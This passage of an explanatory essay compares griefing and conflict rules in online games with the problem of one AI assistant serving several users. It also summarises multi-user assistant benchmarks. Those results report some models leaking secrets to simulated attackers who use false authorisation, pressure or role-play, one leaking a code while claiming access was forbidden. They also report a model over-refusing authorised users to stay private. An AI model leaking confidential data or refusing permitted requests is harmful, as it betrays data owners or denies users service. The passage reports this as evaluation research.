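But a flag covers only the acts its designers thought of. On the MUDs Koster knew, players who could not attack an enemy would heal whatever monster he was fighting, or drop potions beside a friend in the middle of a duel. Sanderson expected worse from troublemakers who switched combat off. They could block doorways, follow people around and hold stolen goods for others, and no player could attack them. Under an opt-in system, players can't deal with such people themselves, so the operator has to pay staff to do it.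 Koster had thought this would cost too much in a large game, but admitted that *EverQuest* had proved him wrong.

### When two groups want the same dragon

None of these arrangements helps when peaceful players want the same thing. Two groups waiting for the same rare monster can spoil the game for each other even if neither attacks the other.

Before *EverQuest*'s release, its producer, Brad McQuaid, explained to Sanderson that the player or group that did the most damage to a monster would get all the experience points and the right to its treasure, no matter who struck the last blow. This rule stopped people from stealing a kill at the last moment, and the software could apply it without considering players' accounts of what happened. But it also favoured stronger players. Sanderson pointed out that an experienced player could go to a beginners' area, do most of the damage to every monster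 and leave the beginners with nothing. The rule made no exception for beginners who had been there first.

The largest monsters took dozens of players to kill but left only a few items of treasure, which the guild then had to divide among its members. Many guilds used "dragon kill points", or DKP, a private currency that members earned by taking part in raids and spent on treasure. The details varied between guilds, but in a simple version, members placed sealed bids of points for each item.

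Forty members go on a raid and earn 10 points each. The dragon leaves one sword, which three of them want. Asa has 120 points, Bren has 90 and Cole has 40. Asa would quite like the sword and bids 50, Bren badly wants it and bids 80, and Cole bids all 40. Bren wins and spends 80 points. After the next raid everybody earns another 10, so Asa has 130, Bren has 20 and Cole has 50. Asa bids 45 for a shield, Cole bids 50 and Bren can't go above 20, so Cole gets it. Each item has gone to the person who was willing to give up the most points for it, even though Asa had the most points both times. Asa still has all 130 points and can outbid either of them next time.

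DKP gives up equality between old and new members. Someone who joins now and attends every raid with Asa will stay 130 points behind until Asa spends something. The two raids also created 800 points, of which the winners spent only 130. If that continues, members will have more and more points to bid for the same few items, and prices will probably rise. Some guilds dealt with this by fixing prices, which made the bids less informative, or by dividing each winner's payment among the people on the raid instead of creating new points.

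The method also works only if members want the same kinds of things and accept points as compensation for going without. Asa can lose a sword today and buy a better one next month. But the Habitat players who thought murder had no place in their world weren't asking for a larger share of anything, and Dilip is unlikely to let Owen publish a nest site in return for points.

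## Can one AI assistant serve users who disagree?

Suppose Dilip finds bee-eaters nesting in a sandpit and tells the birdwatchers' shared assistant, but wants the site kept secret. Owen then asks the assistant to announce the nests. If it stays silent, it sides with Dilip. If the group has a rule for such cases, the assistant can apply it, and recent models do this fairly well, though not reliably. But studying the two men's preferences more closely won't show which rule to use.

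### Why models are built for one user

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role, usually system (for standing instructions), user or assistant. Owen's and Dilip's messages share the user role, and only ordinary text tells them apart. Yang and colleagues marked speakers' names in three ways, including formal tags, and found that the choice made little difference to how well models protected confidential information.

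Developers also train models as if each model had one user. A developer first trains the model on many requests, each paired with one good reply, to make that reply more likely. Raters then compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each reply a score, r. It estimates the probability that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

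Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer reply A, which reveals a nest site, to reply B, which withholds it. The replies' scores, r_A and r_B, fit these preferences best when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, so the gap between them is about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent or 40 percent are appalled by reply A. Further training then pushes the model towards the higher-scoring reply for all users.

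### The problem in symbols

Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant's task as finding the action *a* that gives the largest weighted sum of its users' utilities, within certain rules:

maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ) over a ∈ 𝒜, subject to a ∈ F(Cˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

- 𝒜 is the set of all possible actions, such as replying, using a tool or revealing something.
- *i* numbers the users from 1 to N, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
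- Uᵢ is user *i*'s utility, a number for how well the action serves that person, including their privacy.
- Cᵢ is that user's private information, and pᵢ is their level of authority.
- wᵢ is the weight that user's utility carries. It is zero or more, and somebody outside the model sets it.
- Π is the policy, Cˢʰᵃʳᵉ is the information that the policy lets the assistant see, and F is the set of actions that the policy permits.

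The policy can contain precedence rules and access rules. When requests conflict, a precedence rule prevents the assistant from satisfying one person at the expense of someone with more authority. An access rule lets the assistant reveal private information only to people named in the policy. Both are hard limits, so the assistant must follow them however much other users would benefit if it didn't.

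In a weighted sum of users' utilities, the weight doesn't matter if there is only one user. But when six users share an assistant, somebody has to choose the weights, the policy and a way of measuring utility, and the users are likely to argue about those choices.

### Four rules for one nest

The birdwatchers could post the exact site now, post only the general area, post the exact site after the chicks have flown, or post nothing. The table gives invented utilities for Marta, Owen, Dilip, Colin and the other two members, Ines and Hugh. Posting nothing counts as 0 for everyone, so a negative number means a member would rather the group posted nothing. Dilip fears that even the general area would lead a few people to the sandpit. Owen thinks a late post would only advertise that the group had kept a secret.

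| Member | Exact site now | Area only | Exact site later | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Owen | 6 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Dilip | −10 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colin | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hugh | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

Four reasonable rules lead to four different actions:

- Equal weights favour posting the area only, which has the highest total.
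- A majority vote favours posting the exact site now, the first choice of four members out of six.
- A ranking by authority favours posting the exact site later, because Marta is the operator and that is her first choice.
- An individual veto leaves only silence. Dilip blocks the first two options and Owen blocks the third.

The weights and the policy can change the result too. If Dilip's utility counted four times, posting later would score 15 and posting the area 13. If the policy allowed exact nest sites to be shared only with members, it would rule out both exact posts before the scores were added up.

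Each rule also has a drawback. The majority vote ignores how much Dilip minds. The veto protects him but leaves the group with an outcome that every member ranks below some other option. Adding up utilities accounts for how strongly people feel, but only if Dilip's −10 and Owen's 6 are on the same scale and both men report them honestly.

### Why users might misstate what they want

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer. The robot and the person share an objective, so the person has every reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to several people. The robot's objective is now to do what is best for the group, but each person wants what is best for themselves and may therefore mislead the robot.

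Dilip could do this under equal weights. If he claimed −20 for the exact site now and −10 for the area, the totals would be 0 for the exact site now, 7 for the area and 9 for posting later. Posting later, which he prefers, would win. Owen could then claim −6 for posting later, lowering its total to 4 and putting the area back in front, but by then the claimed numbers would be a poor measure of what anyone wants.

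Honest behaviour can also mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues study a robot that lets people take turns choosing among options, sees what they choose but not how much they gain, and then chooses an option itself. This works with one person who always picks their favourite. With several people, the robot's choices can lose welfare at every later step, because people's favourites don't reveal a good compromise. Posting only the area has the highest total in the table but is nobody's first choice, so an assistant that only watched what each birdwatcher did alone would never see anyone do it.

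They also apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A method is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. When people's own demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person choose. Allowing chance adds only random mixtures of similar methods, such as drawing a member's name and letting that person decide.

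The proposed remedy is to make people give something up when they mislead the robot. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random, and the first two have voted for B and C. The third slightly prefers A to B and likes C much less. Voting for A would produce a three-way tie, while voting for B would ensure that B wins, so the third voter can benefit from voting dishonestly. But if people vote for an option by doing it themselves, the third voter must give up doing A to vote for B. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate that a third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie when voting requires no such sacrifice. The share falls to a ninth when the voter cares equally about their own action and the robot's.

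Dragon kill points worked in a similar way, since a raider who exaggerated how much a sword mattered had to spend more points on it. But a birdwatcher can type "this is extremely important to me" to an AI assistant without giving anything up.

### What the impossibility theorems do and don't rule out

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three conditions at once: it ranks A above B if everyone does, it compares A with B using only how people rank those two, and it doesn't simply copy one person's ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses these conditions in the context of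 AI.

For the birdwatchers, this means that Marta can't find a voting method with no drawbacks, however clever the assistant is. The six may still reach a sensible decision about the nest. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets its conditions for every possible set of rankings, and this group has only one set at a time. The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. A sum of utilities uses more information, so it can avoid Arrow's result, but it requires comparable scores and gives people the incentives to exaggerate that Gibbard described.

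Some kinds of disagreement avoid both problems. If the six are deciding how many days to delay a post, and each likes a delay less the further it is from their favourite, they can choose the middle favourite (with six people, the lower of the two middle ones). Owen, who wants no delay, gains nothing by lying. His favourite is already below the middle, so he could change the result only by pretending to want a longer delay, which would move it further from what he wants.

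A lottery wouldn't help Dilip either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a model's possible replies as candidates and proposes training the model to match a voting rule that can give each reply a probability instead of picking one winner. This may be a fair way to handle recurring questions, but once a single reply reveals a nest's location, later replies can't make it secret again.

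Social choice theory also takes the list of voters as given. The table, for example, leaves out the sandpit's owner and the bee-eaters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that the theory seems unable to settle whose interests count or how to measure them.

### What models do when nobody has chosen a rule

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested three models on joint decisions where two common rules lead to different choices. In one case, two people rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D is better for the worse-off person.

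When the request didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of such cases. When the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended one option in only one of 1,200 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus never did. Instead, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. They still made a recommendation in at least 83 percent of cases where both people had the same favourite, so the instruction didn't just suppress recommendations in general.

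The models applied either rule without error when told which one to use, but they differed when they weren't told. On invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total 95.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 43.9 percent of the time. On real film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure dropped to 55.6 percent. Repeating the same question changed the answer in 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model. A group that doesn't choose a rule may therefore get a different one from each model, or from the same model when it asks again.

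Du's cases had only two users, who gave numerical ratings and did not negotiate. But Marta could apply the remedy by adding just one sentence that tells the assistant to come back to the group whenever reasonable rules give different results.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can follow a rule that someone has already set. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, gives 26 models three kinds of task. It fixes the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance, so it does not cover disputes like the one over the nest.

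In the instruction-following task, two to ten simulated colleagues send requests at once, and requests from those with more authority take precedence. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about the progress. In 304 cases, the model lists the requests it would accept. Its F1 score is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. A model that accepts four requests, three of them correctly, when it should have accepted five, scores 6/9, or 67 percent. Another 1,298 cases test whether the model carries out the requests by checking details that software can verify, such as a 100-word limit.

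The access-control task has 216 cases. The model must protect confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Unauthorised users try to get it by asking, falsely claiming to be authorised, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing confidential, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for.

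The third task, also with 216 cases, is to arrange a meeting. Everyone states their availability at the start in half of the cases, and the model has to ask for it in the rest. The model succeeds if the meeting time suits every required participant.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
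| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly every model carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 to 62 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94 to 87, while GLM-5.3's fell only three points. To test whether other users' requests caused the errors, Yang and colleagues gave four models only the top-ranking user's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by 6, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. So other users' requests made some models less accurate but don't explain all the errors.

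They also gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore the titles. Three of the four models managed this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 7 points. It had evidently been relying partly on its own assumptions about rank, which could matter in a hobby club where nobody has a title.

Models tended to protect privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 percent on privacy in the first round and 91.1 percent in the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an attacker a secret session code while insisting that access was forbidden.

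Some models kept secrets by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.2 had a perfect privacy score but served only 61 percent of authorised users. When the same cases were rerun with one person speaking to it alone, it served 99.5 percent of authorised users but leaked to a lone attacker in about a third of cases, so other people's presence had made it more guarded with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less guarded around other people, and its privacy score fell three times as far over a conversation when they were present. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, which shows that a model can keep secrets without refusing legitimate requests.

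Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Llama 3 70B wrote that everyone had agreed on 10:30 on Wednesday, although Rupert, a required participant, had said he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00. When a single organiser who knew everybody's calendar replaced the participants, success rose by 15 to 32 points, even though the constraints were the same. Keeping track of separate people was evidently difficult in itself, and larger groups made it harder.

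In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested an external gate that passed only the highest-ranking users' requests to the model. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 49.5 to 64.8 percent. Qwen3-30B's fell from 60.3 to 55.2 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Deleting a request may also remove context the model needs. The gate was an "oracle" that knew in advance whose requests should take priority, so its results indicate what perfect filtering could achieve, not what Marta could install. Giving the model a verified list of people and their authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 6.

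Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the access and meeting tasks. When GPT-4o-mini played them instead, meeting success dropped by 3 to 28 points with the same assistants, so the absolute meeting scores depend partly on how well the simulated users negotiate. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases generally plausible, but simulated users have nothing at stake. The scores also go out of date quickly, as the gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5 suggests.

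### Later benchmarks and real groups

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real disagreement. Groups of simulated travellers have private wishes about sights, food and budgets, which the assistant must find out before planning the trip. It can ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the journey, but splitting into three parties lowers the group's total score by two points. The fairness score divides the worst-served traveller's utility by the best-served traveller's. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 54 percent. No model produced a physically workable plan more than 12 percent of the time, so much of the difficulty lay in planning any workable trip.

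*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real group chats in which an assistant had taken part. In one, the group moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April and later asked for a reminder. Even when given the whole chat, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one remembered fact and 0.303 when the history contained conflicting facts. Most of these conflicts were easier in principle than Owen and Dilip's, because the group had already replaced the old plan with a new one. A specialised memory system recalled more facts than the same model reading the whole chat (0.621 against 0.570) but was much worse at using them (0.247 against 0.431).

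Experiments with live groups have had more encouraging results, but on an easier problem. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information the others lacked, and everyone earned a bonus if all three chose correctly. An AI facilitator, which didn't know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned hasty agreement. It raised the success rate from 33 to 57 percent, whether it spoke to the whole group or sent each person private messages. However, the members of each group all wanted the same thing, and the facilitator helped them pool what they knew. That wouldn't reconcile Owen with Dilip, since both already know where the nest is.

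In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) studied conflicting preferences using a system that analyses a conflict, proposes a resolution and revises it after feedback. Their 12 participants found the system useful, but Lee and colleagues also stressed that users need to check the resolutions themselves.

### Which of the games' methods have a counterpart

Separate memories are the nearest equivalent of the Trammel split. *AIM* (2026) describes an earlier design, Collaborative Memory, that gives users private stores as well as a shared one and controls who can use each. This design is enough when users disagree only about matters like report length.

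Giving each user a private copy of the assistant removes a conflict only where the users share no state. Even if Owen and Dilip each had an assistant, the group would still have one public page, one budget and one nest. Each copy also has to keep its user's information private. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, gave models the profiles of two simulated people in a virtual room and had one person ask about the other. In 45 percent of its answers, one model used details that the other person had never revealed. A strict privacy instruction reduced these disclosures but also made the model refuse to answer questions whose answers were public. Software could avoid relying on the model's discretion by keeping Dilip's notes out of the model's input whenever Owen is asking.

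Opt-in flags have a counterpart too. Dilip could mark a sighting as "not for publication", and the software could block any entry from being posted without its owner's consent, much as *EverQuest* blocked an attack unless both characters were flagged for combat. The assistant would then be unable to post the entry, but Owen could still ask for a public walk whose route happens to pass the sandpit.

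## How did griefers exploit virtual worlds, and what stopped them?

Owen's walk past the sandpit would get around Dilip's flag, but Owen only wants people to see the bee-eaters. A griefer looks for the same sort of gap to spoil things for somebody else.

Intent separates griefing from rough play or clumsiness, but operators can't observe it. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, describe this difficulty in *League of Legends*, a game played in teams of five, mostly strangers. A player who keeps dying may be sabotaging the team or may just be bad at the game. Customs also differ between games, and some griefers don't see what they do as griefing. Operators had more success targeting the methods griefers used, because software can count objects and record who broke what.

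### A massacre that the rules allowed

In early 2006 a *World of Warcraft* player known as Fayejin died of a stroke. Her friends invited everyone on their server, Illidan, to a memorial beside a lake in the game. They planned to record it for her parents, according to San Antonio Current's *When in PvP …*. On 4 March the mourners were queuing to pay their respects when players from the enemy faction charged in and killed them all. One of the guilds responsible posted a video that has been watched millions of times (Gibbs, Carter and colleagues, 2013, *Serenity Now bombs a World of Warcraft funeral*).

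Illidan was a "player-versus-player" server, where anyone could kill members of the other faction in contested areas. One attacker argued that everybody who logged in had signed "an invisible consent contract". Critics answered that the mourners were unarmed and grieving for a real woman. By choosing Illidan, the mourners had accepted that the software would let strangers attack them, so the dispute was over whether it was decent to attack them while they mourned.

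The game's operator could have blocked combat around the lake. But its staff would then have had to decide which gatherings deserved protection, and players in danger could have staged a funeral to get it. Gibbs and colleagues found that people were still arguing seven years later about whether serious matters belong in a game, and they suspect the two sides can't be reconciled.

The raid ruined the memorial but did almost no damage that software could measure, because the mourners' *World of Warcraft* characters soon came back to life.

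### What the griefers wanted

Bartle thought killers enjoyed upsetting people, and the funeral raiders evidently did. "I loved doing it, and seeing you cry here," one wrote. Organised griefers also wanted an audience. They said they did it for the "lulz", or laughs, and *Spectacular Interventions of Second Life* (2009) notes that they treated their disruption as mere play.

Holmes (2013) examines a raid in July 2006 on Habbo Hotel, a chat world for teenagers. Griefers with matching characters blocked the way to its swimming pool and announced that it was closed. Habbo's software didn't let characters walk through each other, so nobody could get past. The raiders said they were protesting against bans on black characters. Holmes calls the rumours of such bans unsubstantiated, and the raiders filled the chat with racist jokes. In Holmes's view, they were attacking seriousness, because they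 thought that nothing online was too important to joke about and that people who disagreed were the funniest targets.

Griefers like the Habbo raiders are hard to deter from inside the game because they take nothing that a designer could withhold. The killers in *Ultima Online*, by contrast, robbed their victims, so a designer could at least try to make killing unprofitable.

### Grey goo in Second Life

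*Second Life* let its users write scripts, small programs that run inside the objects they build. On 23 October 2005 somebody released a sphere named GriefSpawn, which made a copy of itself, and each copy did the same. The Escapist's *The Day the Grid Disappeared* reports that every server in *Second Life* went down, and that by some accounts the spheres eventually numbered 5.4 billion. That number may be exaggerated, but a single sphere would need only 33 doublings to pass it. If each doubling took a minute, Linden Lab's staff would have had about half an hour to react.

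Linden Lab reportedly banned the culprit for life, and it changed the code the next day. A sphere could produce a working copy only by passing on its script, so the company stopped objects from passing things to one another except on their owner's land. Many honest builders and businesses relied on such transfers working everywhere and were furious, and Linden Lab soon reversed the change.

By May 2006 Second Life had a narrower limit, the "grey goo fence". The software tracked families of objects descended from a single original, and counted how often each family created new objects or handed things over. If a family did so too fast, its next attempts failed. *Grey Goo Fence* (Chung, 2006) is a forum thread in which builders questioned a Linden Lab engineer who went by Andrew Linden. One user there gave the limit as 240 new objects in six seconds, or 40 a second. At just under that rate,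 a family could still make about 144,000 objects an hour in one region. Without a limit, a family that doubled every minute would pass that total in 18 minutes and keep accelerating. Francis Chung, one of the builders, understood the fence as a way to slow an attack until staff could deal with it by hand.

Francis Chung had also found that the fence stopped some harmless objects at fewer than 25 events a second. In *Grey goo fence status?* (Chung, 2006), Andrew Linden explained that the software probably gave these objects extra "danger points", which it added to objects that moved physically or copied themselves repeatedly. For example, if each physical object counted twice, a limit of 40 would allow only 20. A teacher's object, which handed out examples to a class of fewer than ten people at about 20 deliveries a minute, hit the fence repeatedly, and more than half of its deliveries failed.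 Andrew Linden suspected a recent rule about objects' names, called it "just a Bad Idea" and removed it from the next version.

Linden Lab also exempted objects that a user was wearing from the limit on creating other objects. This restored some of what builders had lost at little risk, because the wearer had to be present and so couldn't flood the whole world at once.

Griefers also adapted their attacks to avoid detection. *Grid Attacks and Approaches to Cope* (2006) describes three attacks on 18 September by objects that paused between copies so that they were harder to notice. Landowners could disable scripts on their plots, but these objects had enough momentum to drift across. Two months later, spinning gold rings filled the landscape. Linden Lab cleaned out the servers within 15 minutes, and things were roughly normal after two hours, according to The Register's *Second life plagued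 by 'grey goo' attack* (2006). The computer scientist Stefan Savage told TechNewsWorld's *Second Life Target of Self-Replicating Worm* that the rings' author had evidently found a hole in the filters. The attack again hurt honest users, who were left without working scripts for a time, Mikko (2006) reported in *Worms in Second Life*.

An early user complained in the *Grey Goo Fence* thread that Linden Lab kept restricting everyone instead of going after the few people responsible. The Escapist had made much the same argument about the 2005 ban on transfers, comparing it to changing the laws of physics because somebody had committed a crime. Andrew Linden regretted the lost possibilities but thought that only technical limits would work as *Second Life* grew. He seems right about objects that double every minute, because no moderator could keep up with them and banning their maker doesn't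 stop existing copies.

Limiting the number of objects helps much less against a single offensive building. GriefSpawn's maker belonged to the W-Hats, a group whose members had put up giant swastikas and a burning World Trade Center, and had apparently tried to drive neighbouring landowners away. In another attack Holmes describes, griefers flooded a businesswoman's room with flying penises after she had boasted to the press about her *Second Life* fortune. Software could have limited how many there were, but even one would have made the point, and the same tools also produced everything worth visiting in *Second Life*.

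### Claims, logs and rollback in Minecraft

On an unprotected Minecraft server, anyone who finds a house can take it apart block by block. Administrators can prevent this with a land-claim plugin such as GriefPrevention. A player marks out a plot, and the plugin checks every attempt to change a block inside it, allowing only those by the owner or people the owner has approved. A lock protects a single chest or door in the same way.

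Land claims make honest players less spontaneous, because a passer-by can't mend a neighbour's bridge without permission. Somebody can also claim good land just to keep others off it, and a claim doesn't prevent a person from building a swastika on the next plot.

Administrators can instead leave land open and repair damage afterwards. A logging plugin such as CoreProtect records when and where each change happened, which player made it and what was there before. Suppose that at 9 p.m. Jo removes 60 blocks from Kit's stone tower and takes 12 diamonds from a chest. Restoring the whole server from a copy made at 8:55 would bring the tower back but erase everything other players had done since. With a log, the administrator can have the software reverse only the changes Jo made within 30 blocks of the tower during the past two hours.

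A rollback can go wrong in small ways. If a friend has already patched the tower with glass, the rollback may replace the glass with stone. It also returns the diamonds to the chest, so if Jo has given the stolen ones to someone else, the server now has 24. If Jo set fire to a wooden tower, the log may list fire as the cause of most of the damage, without Jo's name.

An administrator can also let ordinary players read the log. Kit could then click on the hole in the tower and see Jo's name without waiting for help, and Jo, knowing this, might have left the tower alone. Players lose some privacy, because the log also shows where they have been and what they were doing.

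Rollback makes governing much easier because the administrator doesn't have to decide whether Jo was malicious, careless or mistaken about whose tower it was. The same command repairs the damage in each case. The administrator can also act on thin evidence, since they can usually reverse a mistaken rollback. Neither advantage applies to harassment, such as what Mr. Bungle did in LambdaMOO's living room. Someone has to decide what the words meant and whether the target had agreed to that kind of talk, and even if the words are deleted, the target has already read them.

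### Bans, bad names and false reports

When operators can't undo the harm, they have to deal with the person who caused it. Many start with a warning or a short ban and move on to longer bans. These graduated penalties give a thoughtless player a chance to improve. They also limit the harm from a wrong verdict, since an innocent player can put up with losing a day. But they allow a determined griefer several more attempts.

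Even a permanent ban may not keep a griefer out. According to LinuxInsider, one griefer said he and his associates had had hundreds, if not thousands, of accounts, and the Habbo raiders had a program that reactivated banned ones. Letting newcomers join easily also lets banned players return easily. A ban works best when the account holds something its owner would miss, such as years of progress in a game.

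Some operators hoped that public reputations would help deter griefers, but *Ultima Online*'s killers had learned to manipulate theirs. Reputations had a more basic problem in *Second Life*, according to The Escapist, because the W-Hats enjoyed being notorious and would have welcomed a low rating.

Griefers can also use penalties against innocent players. *Dota 2*, a team game similar to *League of Legends*, automatically muted players whom others had reported for abusive chat. Its developers said that abuse fell significantly. Players said that abuse continued and that griefers were using the reports to silence innocent people, according to Blackburn and Kwak. If it took four reports to mute someone, four friends could mute anybody they disliked, because the software would count their reports without checking whether they were true. Raising the number would make this harder but would leave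 real abusers talking for longer.

### The League of Legends Tribunal

In May 2011, Riot Games opened the Tribunal for its game *League of Legends*. Experienced players acted as a jury, reviewing reports before any punishment.

After a match, players could report someone for offences such as verbal abuse or "intentional feeding" (letting the enemy kill you on purpose). A player who collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches went to the Tribunal. Riot picked up to five of those matches at random and removed the players' names. Jurors could read the whole chat, the scores and the reporters' comments before voting to punish or pardon. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), about 100 to 150 jurors voted on each case, and the majority decided. Penalties ranged from a week's ban to a permanent one.

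Riot's use of jurors made false reports much less dangerous. Reports from four friends were no longer enough to get someone punished, and jurors could see whether the chat supported the complaint. Riot also capped the number of cases a juror could judge in a day, set a minimum time for each case, and let jurors skip hard ones.

By the Tribunal's first anniversary, in May 2012, players had cast more than 47 million votes. According to Riot's figures, reproduced in *Tribunal Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary* (Mowen, 2012), 51 percent of cases ended in a guilty verdict and 5.7 percent in a permanent ban. Riot also said that half of the players it had warned just once never came back to the Tribunal. Mowen took this as evidence that the system worked, but Riot gave no comparison with similar players who had received no warning. Some of those players may have quit or opened new accounts, and it presumably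 took many new reports to bring a player back to the Tribunal.

The conviction rate is also hard to interpret. Five months before the anniversary, Riot had said that 94 percent of players who faced the Tribunal were punished. A player who analysed the last 100,000 cases before the Tribunal closed found that 92.7 percent ended in punishment, according to PCGamesN's *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished*. The figures may differ partly because one counts players and the other counts cases, and one player could face several cases. Riot had also made the system stricter in October 2012, when it said that innocent players were very rarely banned and that guilty ones more often escaped, according to Surrender at 20 (2012).

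Jurors had reasons to convict regardless of the evidence. For a time, Riot paid them in game currency for each "successful" penalty. It also scored them on accuracy, which seems to have meant how often they agreed with the majority. If more than 90 percent of cases ended in punishment, a juror who always voted to punish would have scored well without reading the cases.

The Tribunal was also slow. Cases took days or weeks, and Riot wanted to cut that to an hour, according to KitGuru. Riot suspended the Tribunal for what it called an upgrade and never reopened it in its original form. Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) said the jury had been inefficient and "sometimes wildly inaccurate", and blamed the payments for much of the bias. Riot's automated systems could punish abusive chat in less than 15 minutes.

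Those systems partly grew out of the Tribunal's decisions. Blackburn and Kwak had shown this was feasible by training a program on 1.46 million cases. It could tell guilty verdicts from innocent ones about 80 percent of the time. But because it learned to predict jurors' decisions, it would also have learned any tendency they had to convict too readily.

Riot conceded that its automated systems had not yet done as much as the Tribunal about trolling and intentional feeding, the offences in which intent matters most and the chat may contain nothing incriminating. Riot also admitted that players no longer felt they had an effect on bad behaviour. Sparrow (2021), in *How to Govern the Metaverse*, objects to player juries because companies get difficult and upsetting work done for nothing. At a minute per vote, the Tribunal's first 47 million votes would have taken about 780,000 hours.

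### VRChat

In VRChat, which opened in 2017, many people wear headsets and see one another at life size. Users design their own avatars and build their own worlds, and each world can run as several separate rooms, some public and some invitation-only. *Phantoms, Crashers, and Harassers* covers how VRChat was governed up to the spring of 2020.

In January 2018, mobs dressed as small cartoon echidnas roamed the public rooms, boxing people in and shouting the same catchphrase. Users asked for ways to protect themselves, and the developers added a mute button and a block feature that let a user stop seeing and hearing another person. A "safe mode" silenced everybody nearby and turned them grey. The developers also let characters pass through each other, so mobs could no longer trap anyone. That change would have stopped the Habbo raiders at the pool too, and honest users lost little except some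 realism.

People in a room could also vote to eject someone, who then couldn't return for a while. This works against one harasser, but a mob that outnumbers everyone else would win the vote. VRChat's own moderators could temporarily bar a person from public rooms and show them a video explaining why, or disable the account for a fixed period. VRChat also coloured each user's name by trust rank, which was based partly on their experience, friends and contributions. The colour gave people a clue about whom to avoid, though well-behaved newcomers also started with a low rank.

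Some groups used milder methods. At one series of public lectures, a member would jump up and down in front of anyone who had left a microphone on, and the organisers ejected only those who ignored this.

Somebody also used American copyright law against Subcom, an art project in VRChat. The law gives owners a procedure for having infringing material taken down, and this person filed a claim in bad faith. The project's world was offline for a few days while the claim was resolved. Filing the claim took no technical skill, and Subcom's visitors could not counter it by blocking or voting.

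According to the study, this mixture of rules helped people cooperate, and worlds do better when users share in making them. Its evidence comes from 30 hours of video streams, visits to events and discussions on forums. It includes no counts of harassment before and after the new tools, so it shows how VRChat responded to the mobs but not how well the response worked.

Fear of false reports also prevented some useful changes. After a user had a seizure in a public room, players asked for a button to summon a moderator in a medical emergency. The idea stalled because people expected others to press it for fun. Moderators could also find out what was going on by making themselves invisible, but some users worried that they would listen in on private rooms. Users had proposed banning invisibility there in January 2018, and the question was still open when the study ended.

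## How do people disrupt an AI agent that others share?

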